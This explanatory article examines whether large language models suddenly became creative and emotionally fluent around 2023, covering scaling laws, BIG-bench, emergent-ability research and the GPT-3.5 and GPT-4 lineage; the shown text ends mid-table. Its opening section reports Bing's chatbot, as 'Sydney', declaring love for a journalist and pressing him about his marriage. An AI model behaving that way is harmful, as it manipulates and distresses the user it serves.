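# Did large language models suddenly become creative and emotionally fluent around 2023?

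## The claims of 2023 and the meanings of a sudden jump

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, run on these models, and some newer models also take in images. In the first months of 2023, researchers and journalists reported that these models had abruptly gained abilities nobody had trained them for. The reported abilities ranged from guessing film titles to declaring love. The reports used "sudden" and "emergent" so loosely that readers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the models' abilities had jumped.

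### The reports of early 2023

Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (16 March 2023) begins with a puzzle that asks language models to name the film represented by a string of emojis. The simplest models produced nonsense about "a man who is a man", medium-complexity models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo* on its first attempt. The puzzle was one of 204 tasks that researchers had gathered to compare models. On about 5% of the tasks, they found what they called breakthroughs, in which scores rose sharply once models passed a certain size. Ethan Dyer of Google Research, who helped organise the test, said the results surprised him even though he had been trying to expect surprises. The article also reports that accuracy climbed more gradually when Dyer and his colleagues offered the emoji question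 as multiple choice, a result that fits poorly with its headline.

A month earlier, the claims had been about emotion. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described in The New York Times a two-hour conversation with the chatbot that Microsoft had just built into its search engine, Bing. After about an hour, the chatbot produced messages giving its name as Sydney and declaring love for Roose, then insisting that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose wrote that its "emergent abilities" frightened him. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (Pringle, 2023) covered the story in Fortune the next day. The conversation is weak evidence of a new ability because Roose had no older or smaller model to compare with this one. He had also steered the conversation himself, bringing up Carl Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow self" and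 pressing for its darkest wishes. Microsoft's chief technology officer told him that the length and range of the chat might have contributed to the replies. Roose himself concluded that such models "make up emotions where none really exist".

In April the CBS programme *60 Minutes* covered both themes in a segment titled *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* The correspondent Scott Pelley gave Google's chatbot Bard a famous six-word story about unworn baby shoes and asked it to finish it. Five seconds later Bard produced a story about a man whose wife could not conceive and a stranger grieving after a miscarriage, which left Pelley almost speechless. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was less astonished. He said that people have put their emotions into books and novels, that a model trained on those books picks up the patterns, and that "there's nobody there".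 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described one view that the algorithms only repeat what was online and another that they show emergent creativity and reasoning, and he recommended humility.

In reports like these, creative problem-solving meant producing a workable answer to a task for which the model had no ready answer to copy. *What Would the Chatbot Say?*, in Communications of the ACM, retells a favourite example from Sebastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research. He asked OpenAI's model GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing code in a vector graphics language, and it produced a crude but recognisable animal. The crudeness impressed him because he took it as a sign that the model had not copied the drawing from the internet. Emotional mimicry meant producing text that reads as if its writer had feelings, whether or not the model feels anything.

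### How a language model learns

Developers first split their training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", where a typical scheme keeps the common words whole and splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". This keeps the vocabulary to a fixed size and lets the model handle words that were not in its training text.

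The network is a very large mathematical function. Its adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, start as random values, and a model may have from millions to more than a trillion of them. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step on text that can total trillions of tokens. Manyika explained the principle to Pelley with "peanut butter and", which Pelley completed with "jelly".

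Loss measures how badly a model predicted the text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If the right token is "jelly", a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 (with natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Averaged over a lot of text, loss changes in small steps, and no particular value counts as passing.

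Researchers found that average loss falls in a regular way as scale grows, where scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the number of computing operations (FLOP) spent on training. A formula fitted to that fall is a scaling law. In its simplest form it is a power law:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computing used, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing would cut the loss by about 11% throughout the range. A developer can therefore forecast a model's loss before building it.

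The forecast covers the average prediction error over all the text, which can fall steadily even when a particular skill follows a very different pattern. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) distinguishes overall prediction error, which people can extrapolate, from the particular abilities of a model of a given size, which they often cannot. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, an overview from April 2023, begins its list with the same two points, that models get predictably more capable with investment but that many of their important behaviours emerge unpredictably.

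Nolfi argues that learning to predict words produces other skills because good prediction depends on them. To guess what a character in a story will say next, it helps to keep track of what the character wants, and to separate what has happened in the story from what the character knows about. These skills don't have to be trained directly, because any parameter change that improves them also tends to lower the loss. This helps explain why models develop skills nobody programmed, but it doesn't predict when a particular skill will appear or how quickly.

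Prompting means giving a trained model a text, such as a question, and letting it continue. If the prompt contains instructions or worked examples and the model picks up the task from them, this is called in-context learning. For example, given "sea, mer; bread, pain; house," a capable model continues with "maison". In-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Instruction tuning does change the parameters, because developers continue the training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good replies. They often follow this with preference tuning, which rewards the kind of reply that human raters prefer. Without these stages, a model may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Tuning can therefore make a chatbot look far more able without any increase in the size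 of the underlying model.

### Four kinds of jump

**Across model sizes.** The emoji puzzle compares separate networks of different sizes, and the jump appears in the line drawn between their scores. It doesn't mean that any one network suddenly improved. Similarly, when children of different heights reach for a shelf, those above a certain height succeed and the rest fail, even though no child has suddenly grown.

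To show such a jump, researchers need to give the same test to a family of models that differ in little besides scale, with sizes close enough together to show the shape of the rise. Published models rarely meet these conditions. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023), a critical review, points out that the commonly used sizes are around 13, 70 and 150 or more billion parameters, and predicts that models in between would show a smooth transition. It also notes that much else changes along with size. Google's BERT of 2018 had 340 million parameters and about 3.3 billion tokens of training text, while its PaLM of 2022 had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. If PaLM can do something that BERT cannot, the comparison does not show whether the parameters or the text made the difference.

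Another kind of sudden jump occurs during one training run, when a model that has repeatedly failed at a task begins to succeed after a little more training. Detecting it requires saving copies of the model at short intervals during training, giving them all the same test, and plotting their scores against training time. Preferably, this is repeated over several runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), in case one run was a fluke.

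Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's laboratory DeepMind, described such a change to CBS News. He said that AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, starts the morning with random moves, can beat him by lunchtime and is stronger than the world champion by evening. AlphaZero is not a language model, and three observations in a day are too few to show whether it improved suddenly or at a fast, steady rate.

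It is easy to confuse changes across model scale with changes during training. Nolfi writes of a debate about sharp transitions "during the training process", although the work under discussion compared models of different scale. A skill could appear abruptly as models get larger and still develop gradually as each model is trained, or the other way round.

Gradual progress can look sudden to chatbot users because they see only the models that companies release. Similarly, someone who replaces a five-year-old phone finds a much better camera, although the manufacturer improved it every year. Chatbot users also do not know how long a new model existed before its release. Pichai told CBS that Google was holding back more advanced versions of Bard for further testing, so the public could encounter an ability after Google had developed it.

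To check a claim about a new release, researchers need to give the old and new products the same test under the same conditions, and they need some record of what the company changed and when. Bubeck and his colleagues found GPT-4 much better than ChatGPT, but comparing the two products does not show whether size, data or tuning made the difference. The computer scientist Colin Raffel told Communications of the ACM that researchers cannot yet separate what a model can do from how well it understands the prompt. A new release may therefore have gained a skill or only become better at working out what the user wants.

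A sudden jump can be a jump in public attention alone, as when a television series sends an old song to the top of the charts. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* gives roughly this account of ChatGPT, attributing its overnight popularity mainly to a simple interface on top of models that programmers could already access. One could test this account by comparing counts of users, searches or news stories with the scores of the models available before and after the surge.

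*Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to computer science, reports that ChatGPT surprised researchers as well as the public, and that some people had thought such capabilities were a decade away. Their surprise is good evidence that their expectations were wrong, but they could have misjudged steady progress just as easily as a sudden jump.

### Two uses of "emergent"

Much of the confusion in the spring of 2023 came from the word "emergent", which people used both for abilities that nobody explicitly programmed or trained a model to have and for abilities that appear abruptly and unpredictably as models scale up. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) find both uses in the research literature, but they would reserve the word for a stricter sense from complexity science, which requires a new and simpler description of what goes on inside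 the network.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes that engineers design only a network's simple structure and its training procedure, so all of the network's abilities are emergent in the sense of "not explicitly programmed." These include using grammar and knowing that apples grow on trees.

The narrower idea is that abilities appear abruptly as models get larger. This is the idea that matters for forecasting, because a dangerous skill that arrived without warning would leave little time to prepare. It goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and which therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), academic papers use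 this definition most often.

The clearest case of the first without the second comes from the same *60 Minutes* broadcast. Pelley said that a Google program had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it "was not trained to know", and Manyika added that with very little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, replied that the program was PaLM and that Google's own paper on PaLM gives Bengali as 0.026% of the training data, BuzzFeed News reported. Because the dataset was so large, that small share came to roughly 194 million tokens, according to The Daily Beast. The linguist Emily Bender asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

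Google said in its defence that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali text. Its spokesman said the company had trained the model only to complete sentences, not to translate or answer questions, and that those skills had emerged on their own. Nobody had set PaLM translation as a task, so the skill was emergent in the sense of "not explicitly programmed". But the training data included plenty of Bengali, so the claim that the model had taught itself an unseen language was false. The broadcast showed no scores from smaller versions of PaLM or from earlier in its training, so viewers could not tell whether the translation skill had appeared suddenly at some scale or improved gradually as scale increased.

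Even the easier sense is hard to prove if taken strictly, to mean that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the skill. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* argues that no one had shown this for any ability. Companies such as OpenAI do not disclose their training text, and for open models researchers still lacked a method for tracing an output back to the kinds of text behind it. Writing new test questions is only a partial solution, because a new question can closely resemble an old one. This problem, called contamination, affects Bubeck's unicorn as much as any exam. He inferred that GPT-4 had not copied its drawing, but without the training data he could not rule out that it had learned from code for similar pictures. The paper also considers a weaker reading, on which a skill counts as emergent if the developers did not know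 that the data taught it, and remarks that this would make training a language model a very expensive way to find out what is on the web.

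## 2020 to 2022: test scores that stayed flat, then rose with model size

The idea that abilities appear abruptly as models get larger began with an arithmetic test. In 2020 OpenAI trained eight language models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and called the largest GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) then gave the models more than two dozen existing tests and several new ones. They did not train the models further for any test, so the models had to rely on in-context learning.

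### GPT-3's arithmetic

The arithmetic test had ten parts, from two-digit addition to five-digit subtraction, with 2,000 random problems in each. A typical problem was "What is 48 plus 76?", and only the exact answer counted as correct. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition, about 25% on four-digit problems and about 10% on five-digit ones. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only half of the two-digit problems and fewer than 10% of the problems in every other part.

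GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it could have missed some. But the model also often failed to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating the answers rather than recalling them.

On most tests in the paper, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size rather than leaping, even on odd tasks such as unscrambling the letters of a word. The arithmetic curve also has a large gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold step, while every other step in the series was less than threefold. Nobody had trained a model with, say, 50 billion parameters, which might have scored close to the smaller model, close to the larger one or halfway between.

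A few months later, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) measured arithmetic by the loss on the correct answer, which improved smoothly as models grew. But the paper also describes "phases of learning", with an example about American presidents. Tiny models gave the right name hardly any probability. Larger models identified that the question called for a president, but favoured George Washington whether it was about the first president or the second. Only still larger models got both right. By the end of 2020, then, published results showed both smooth and staged improvement, depending on what the researchers had plotted.

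In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) generalized this contrast. They argued that a model's average loss falls so regularly with scale that developers can plan around it, yet a specific ability may appear without warning. Their first example was three-digit addition. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. They compared this to weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely moves. That doesn't explain why addition should jump, and they wrote that it was unclear when or why such jumps happen.

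Their second example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. The third was programming. The share of programs by Google models that solved the given problem changed very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion. This was the smallest rise of the three, but it happened within a doubling in size, so the point of change is much clearer than in the Gopher result. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, were mainly worried about safety. If harmless skills can appear only in larger models, harmful ones might too, and testing small models would not reveal them.

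### BIG-bench and two measures of a curve

BIG-bench, the collection of 204 tasks that included the emoji puzzle, gave a better idea of how common such curves were than three examples could. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, 450 people from 132 institutions wrote tasks they believed were beyond the models of the time. They ran the tasks on models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, and asked human experts to do them too.

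To sort so many curves, the BIG-bench team defined two measures, linearity and breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the formulas. Both start from a list of one task's scores, ordered from the smallest model to the largest:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the difference between one model's score and the next one's. The quantity *I* is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest score does.

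Suppose six models score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Every step is 10 and I is 50, so linearity and breakthroughness both equal 5. Now suppose the models score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50. I is still 50, but four steps are 1 and the last is 46. That large step dominates the mean, so linearity falls to about 2.4. The median step is only 1, so breakthroughness rises to 50. Linearity is high when scores climb in even steps, and breakthroughness is high when most of the climb happens in one or two steps.

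Neither formula accounts for how far apart the models are in size. A skill that improved by the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters would still show its largest step at the largest size gap in the series. In the GPT-3 series that gap is just below the top model, so a breakthrough there partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to build.

The thesis reports that tasks that improved gradually tended to draw on knowledge or memorised facts. Sudden jumps were typical of tasks that took several steps or had brittle metrics, meaning scores that a small change in the output can flip from wrong to right. People therefore suspected from the beginning that scoring had something to do with the jumps.

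### The 2022 list of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei of Google Research and 15 co-authors, named the phenomenon and established the standard way to graph it. The paper drew on earlier results, including those from GPT-3's arithmetic tests and BIG-bench. In practice, an ability counted as emergent if its graph showed performance staying close to random guessing up to some scale and then rising well above it. Each graph plots score against training compute in FLOP. Each point is a separate model, and lines join models of the same family.

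The paper lists the scale at which each ability emerged. Four of its entries give an idea of the range:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
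| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The first entry shows how much a threshold depends on judgement. The paper puts the emergence of three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 got 8% of additions right at that size, according to Ganguli and colleagues' figures. A reader who wanted a model that could usually add would set the threshold at 175 billion.

On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, regardless of model family. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. The parameter counts at which this happened ranged from 70 billion for DeepMind's Chinchilla to 280 billion for Gopher, although the two used similar amounts of computing. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to when an ability will appear.

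Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique in which the prompt includes worked examples with intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. Wei and his co-authors counted a technique as emergent if it gave no benefit, or did harm, until models reached a certain scale. For LaMDA, Google's family of dialogue models, writing out the steps beat answering directly only at about 10²³ FLOP and above.

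The thresholds are less exact than they look in a table. The paper lists thirteen sizes of LaMDA and eight of GPT-3, but only four each of Gopher and Chinchilla and three of PaLM. The Gopher series jumps from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion, a fortyfold increase in both size and computing. A curve through those points shows that the score rose somewhere in between, but not whether it rose suddenly. Each point also usually comes from a single training run, as Zhao and colleagues observe of scaling curves in general, so luck in one run could move a threshold.

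### Word in Context

In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the bank lent her money". GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than random guessing, even though OpenAI's researchers tried several ways of phrasing the question.

Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design might explain why it was weak at comparing two sentences, including judging whether one implies the other. GPT-3 reads text from left to right and learns by predicting what comes next. Other models of the period were bidirectional, meaning that they could use the words on both sides of a position, and many learned by denoising, which means restoring removed or scrambled text. These approaches seemed better suited to comparing sentences, so the researchers suggested building a bidirectional model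 the size of GPT-3.

Google's PaLM then passed the test without any such redesign. It was a left-to-right model like GPT-3, and its score rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters. This comparison is better than most in the paper because all three PaLM models had trained on the same 780 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues noted that experts had seen a failure at the largest available scale and looked for a flaw in the architecture, when a larger model of the same general kind was enough. They concluded that other failures might also disappear with scale, and pointed to dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which no model yet beat chance.

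PaLM's success shows that a bidirectional design was unnecessary, but the first explanation could still be right, because such a design might have solved the problem with a much smaller model. Later in 2022, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* gave some support to the idea that the training objective mattered. Google researchers trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM a little longer on a mixture of denoising exercises. Its score on "navigate", a BIG-bench task that Wei and colleagues listed among those no model could do, rose from 55.3% to 67.0% with no added parameters. The average across 21 hard tasks rose less, from 64.3% to 67.7%, and a few scores fell.

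The researchers chose those 21 tasks partly because PaLM's scores on them stayed flat from 8 to 62 billion parameters and then rose at 540 billion. This suited their purpose, but the collection cannot be used to estimate how common such curves are.

Wei and colleagues noted that the model size needed for an ability can change. They counted 14 BIG-bench tasks, including the emoji film puzzle, on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Better training data, with more code and more languages, or a change in how the model splits up numbers might explain this, but nobody had tested these explanations separately because it would have cost too much. The size needed to benefit from instruction tuning fell even further. At first, instruction tuning helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more and made those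 with 8 billion or fewer worse. Other researchers soon got a similar benefit from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, and OpenAI used human feedback to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model that raters preferred to much larger ones.

### How far scoring explained the jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also considers whether the sudden jumps came from how answers were scored. Under exact match, an answer of several digits gets no credit unless every digit is right, so a model could get steadily closer without scoring a point. For six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump, Wei and colleagues plotted the loss on the correct answers next to the usual scores. In all six, loss was already improving among the smaller models while their scores were still at or near chance, so these models were getting better in some way that the scores didn't measure.

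But on the three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the loss curve bent at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss improved for the wrong options as well as the right one. Wei and colleagues attributed this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. A probability close to zero adds heavily to the loss, so a model that avoids such values can lower its average loss on both right and wrong options without getting better at telling them apart. The losses for right and wrong options separated only at a larger scale, where accuracy also rose.

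*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found a similar separation for a different kind of jump, one that happens during training. The paper compares 12 BIG-bench tasks with steady curves and 6 with breakthrough curves, and tracks the models' progress by their perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Accuracy on the breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point.

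Wei and colleagues concluded that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, for three reasons. Many of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and Word in Context, which have no long answers that a single wrong digit could spoil. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained when they gave partial credit. Strict marking of final answers could not explain why the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning also went from useless to useful.

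The argument from multiple-choice tests is weaker than it looks. These tests remove the problem of long answers, but accuracy still gives each question full credit or none. If the probability of the right option rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong one stays at 35%, the score does not change. From April 2023, other researchers reanalysed the same arithmetic and BIG-bench data with this in mind. The partial-credit results are harder to dismiss, although they cover only three tasks. Even so, Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the paper's analysis of loss could not predict the scale at which the next ability would appear.

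### Creativity and emotion in the 2022 results

This research barely covers the abilities that made headlines in 2023. The paper's main list has 23 entries, mostly on arithmetic, exam questions, fact-checking and ways of prompting. None is about inventing stories or talking with feeling, though one entry covers "many" BIG-bench tasks, some of which are closer to those abilities.

Two of the co-authors judged by eye which of the 210 tasks then in the collection had emergent curves. They listed 67, about a third of the total, whereas Quanta Magazine, which reported breakthroughs on about 5%, was using a different rule. Of the 67, 42 had risen above chance only with PaLM. Among the subject labels that contributors had attached to their tasks, "social reasoning" and "emotional understanding" were in the top five by share of emergent tasks, ahead of arithmetic. Most labels covered fewer than twenty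 tasks, so a handful of curves could change the ranking, and Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend in it. The emergent tasks included spotting irony and answering questions about social situations, while scores for guessing an emotion from emojis improved smoothly. These tasks tested whether a model could recognise something about people, not whether it could write a comforting reply.

The GPT-3 paper came closest in this period to testing whether models could write convincingly. Brown and colleagues had models of different sizes write news articles of about 200 words, and asked around 80 Americans per model to tell them from human ones. Readers judged correctly 76% of the time with the smallest model, between 60% and 68% with the next five (up to 6.7 billion parameters), 55% with the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% with GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Short news reports are a narrow test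 of writing, and the prompt had shown the models three real articles to imitate. Still, readers could barely tell GPT-3's articles from human ones in 2020, almost three years before Sydney's declaration of love, and on this measure there was no long flat stretch before a sudden rise.

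## November 2022 to March 2023: why ChatGPT and GPT-4 looked like a jump

GPT-3's short news articles already passed for human work in 2020, but few people outside the industry had used the model. ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, was the first large language model most people used, and GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Anyone who compared these two with GPT-3 was comparing models released up to three years apart, and OpenAI had released several others in between.

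### The models that most people skipped

OpenAI called the full-size GPT-3 davinci. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's documentation to trace the models built from it. Tuning davinci on good replies to instructions produced text-davinci-001, while training it on code produced a separate branch for programming. In 2022 OpenAI released code-davinci-002, trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of code. This model became the base of the GPT-3.5 series: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and finally gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version. The documentation did not explain how the training of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differed.

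Programmers could use these models, but even people who followed OpenAI could easily miss how they were related. A week after ChatGPT appeared, AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5. OpenAI (2022) wrote that the model underneath ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, so the public got access to it most of a year later.

*GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran the same tests on the whole series under the same conditions. One test, Natural Questions, had the models answer factual questions from memory after seeing one worked example.

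| Model | How OpenAI made it | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 before any tuning | 17.8 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 with early instruction tuning | 7.1 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 tuned on good replies | 23.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | new base model, trained on text and code | 29.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | the new base model, tuned on good replies | 28.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | further tuned with human ratings | 38.1 |
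| gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | tuned for chat | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | undisclosed | 48.4 |

Someone who went straight from GPT-3 to the chat model would have seen the score more than double, then rise another nine points with GPT-4. People who used every version would have seen smaller, less steady gains and one large drop, when an early attempt at instruction tuning cut GPT-3's score by more than half.

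Part of the jump remains even when the intermediate models are included. The score rose by ten points between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT together as new releases. On this test, at least, the models did improve at the end of November 2022.

Other tests did not show the same improvement. Ye and colleagues ran six of the models, up to gpt-3.5-turbo, on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task, and found no steady rise from one version to the next. On most tasks text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002, and on two it did worse. In one test, the models read laptop reviews and judged the writer's opinion of a particular feature. Without worked examples, accuracy barely changed between text-davinci-001 (85.3%) and gpt-3.5-turbo (85.7%). Code-davinci-002,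 which had no instruction tuning, scored highest at 93.2%, but the researchers tried it on only 100 reviews.

### What changed besides scale

The original GPT-3, davinci, was awkward to use. Ye and colleagues found that when they removed the word "Answer" from the end of a prompt, it often gave no answer they could score. Worked examples helped greatly on some tasks, such as picking out names in a text, because they showed the model the form the answer should take. They made little difference on others, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Instruction tuning removed much of this awkwardness. Nolfi cites an analysis of Meta's LLaMA models which found that they were better at recognising the instruction words in a prompt after tuning.

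OpenAI trained ChatGPT in two stages. First, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Then trainers ranked different replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer, and repeatedly adjusted the chatbot so that the reward model scored its replies higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, and the main change in ChatGPT was the dialogue data.

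In the announcement, OpenAI compared the two models' answers to a trick question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited Columbus was to be there. ChatGPT answered that he had died in 1506, then described what would have surprised him if he had come in 2015. A reply like ChatGPT's makes a chatbot seem quick-witted, but OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT caught such errors.

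Training on human ratings rewards a model for whatever raters like, including its manner as well as its accuracy. Ye and colleagues concluded that this training made replies more human-like but made the models worse at some tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the milder side effect that ChatGPT wrote too much, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. A user could therefore have noticed a large improvement in conversation that would not show up in tests of reading or labelling text. This would help explain why claims about emotional fluency arrived with the chatbots, including Bing's, rather than with GPT-3.

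The chat format also let people ask a follow-up question or object to an answer without having to write a new prompt from scratch. OpenAI made ChatGPT free during what it called a research preview. Neither change added any ability to the underlying model.

### Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence

The strongest claim that GPT-4 itself was a leap came from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al., March 2023) describes months of experiments with an early, unreleased version of GPT-4. Bubeck and his colleagues distrusted standard tests because the questions might have been in GPT-4's training data, so they invented unusual tasks, looked closely at the answers and asked follow-up questions, an approach they compared to psychology. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence,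 meaning a system with broad abilities at about human level.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" describes a test in which GPT-4 had to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming. GPT-4 produced a verse version of the standard argument. The proof is in countless textbooks and the internet is full of rhymes, so the novelty lay in combining the two, which is harder than reciting either.

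The other task was to draw a unicorn in code. To test whether GPT-4 had simply memorised a drawing, the researchers removed the horn from the code, altered the rest and asked the model to add the horn back. It put the horn in the right place, which suggests that it could tell which part of the code drew the head. Although GPT-4 could accept images when OpenAI announced it, this early version worked only with text. The researchers also repeated the original request over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the unicorns became more sophisticated, so at least this skill improved in stages before the public saw the model.

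The evidence has serious weaknesses. Selected examples show that a model can do something, but not how often it succeeds. Bubeck and his colleagues described their own method as subjective and informal. Outside researchers could not repeat the tests because they never had access to the early model, and the public version had been trained further. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and training data secret, so outsiders could not check whether the tasks had appeared in that data.

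### Were the abilities only in-context learning?

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (Lu et al., 2023) tried to separate what a model can do unaided from what the prompt or later tuning adds. Lu and colleagues tested tuned and untuned models from four families (GPT, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. If an ability appears with scale alone, large untuned models should show it without examples.

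Under those conditions, they found that the larger models showed an emergent ability on only two tasks, one testing grammar with made-up words and the other testing knowledge of Hindu mythology. The first depends on recognizing sentence structure and the second on memory, so neither is good evidence of reasoning. On the other tasks, the apparent emergence depended on examples in the prompt or on instruction tuning.

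Lu and colleagues proposed that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without being shown examples, because the instruction is enough to indicate which familiar pattern to continue. In support, they found that tuned models without examples tended to succeed on the same tasks as untuned models with examples. If they are right, ChatGPT could have looked like a breakthrough without many new skills, because ordinary requests could now trigger skills that had previously required a carefully built prompt.

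This explanation only partly solves the puzzle, because in-context learning also improves with scale. A person who gets a useful answer may also not care which mechanism produced it. Not everyone treats emergent abilities and in-context learning as alternatives. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a tacit consensus in the media that emergent abilities are in-context learning.

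The results also come from models with at most 175 billion parameters and do not cover GPT-4. The crucial comparison requires an untuned version of the model, which companies seldom release for their best systems. Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Tuning can probably still expose existing skills in these newer models, but the finding that there was no sign of reasoning without examples is much less likely to apply, because their training differs so much.

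### Testing the date with later measures

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, researchers extended the index back to December 2021, which makes it possible to see how far GPT-4 was ahead of earlier models. These are some of the models that set a new record:

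| Date | Model | Index | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Gopher | 104.0 | 82–110 |
| January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110.0 | 94–127 |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 118–131 |
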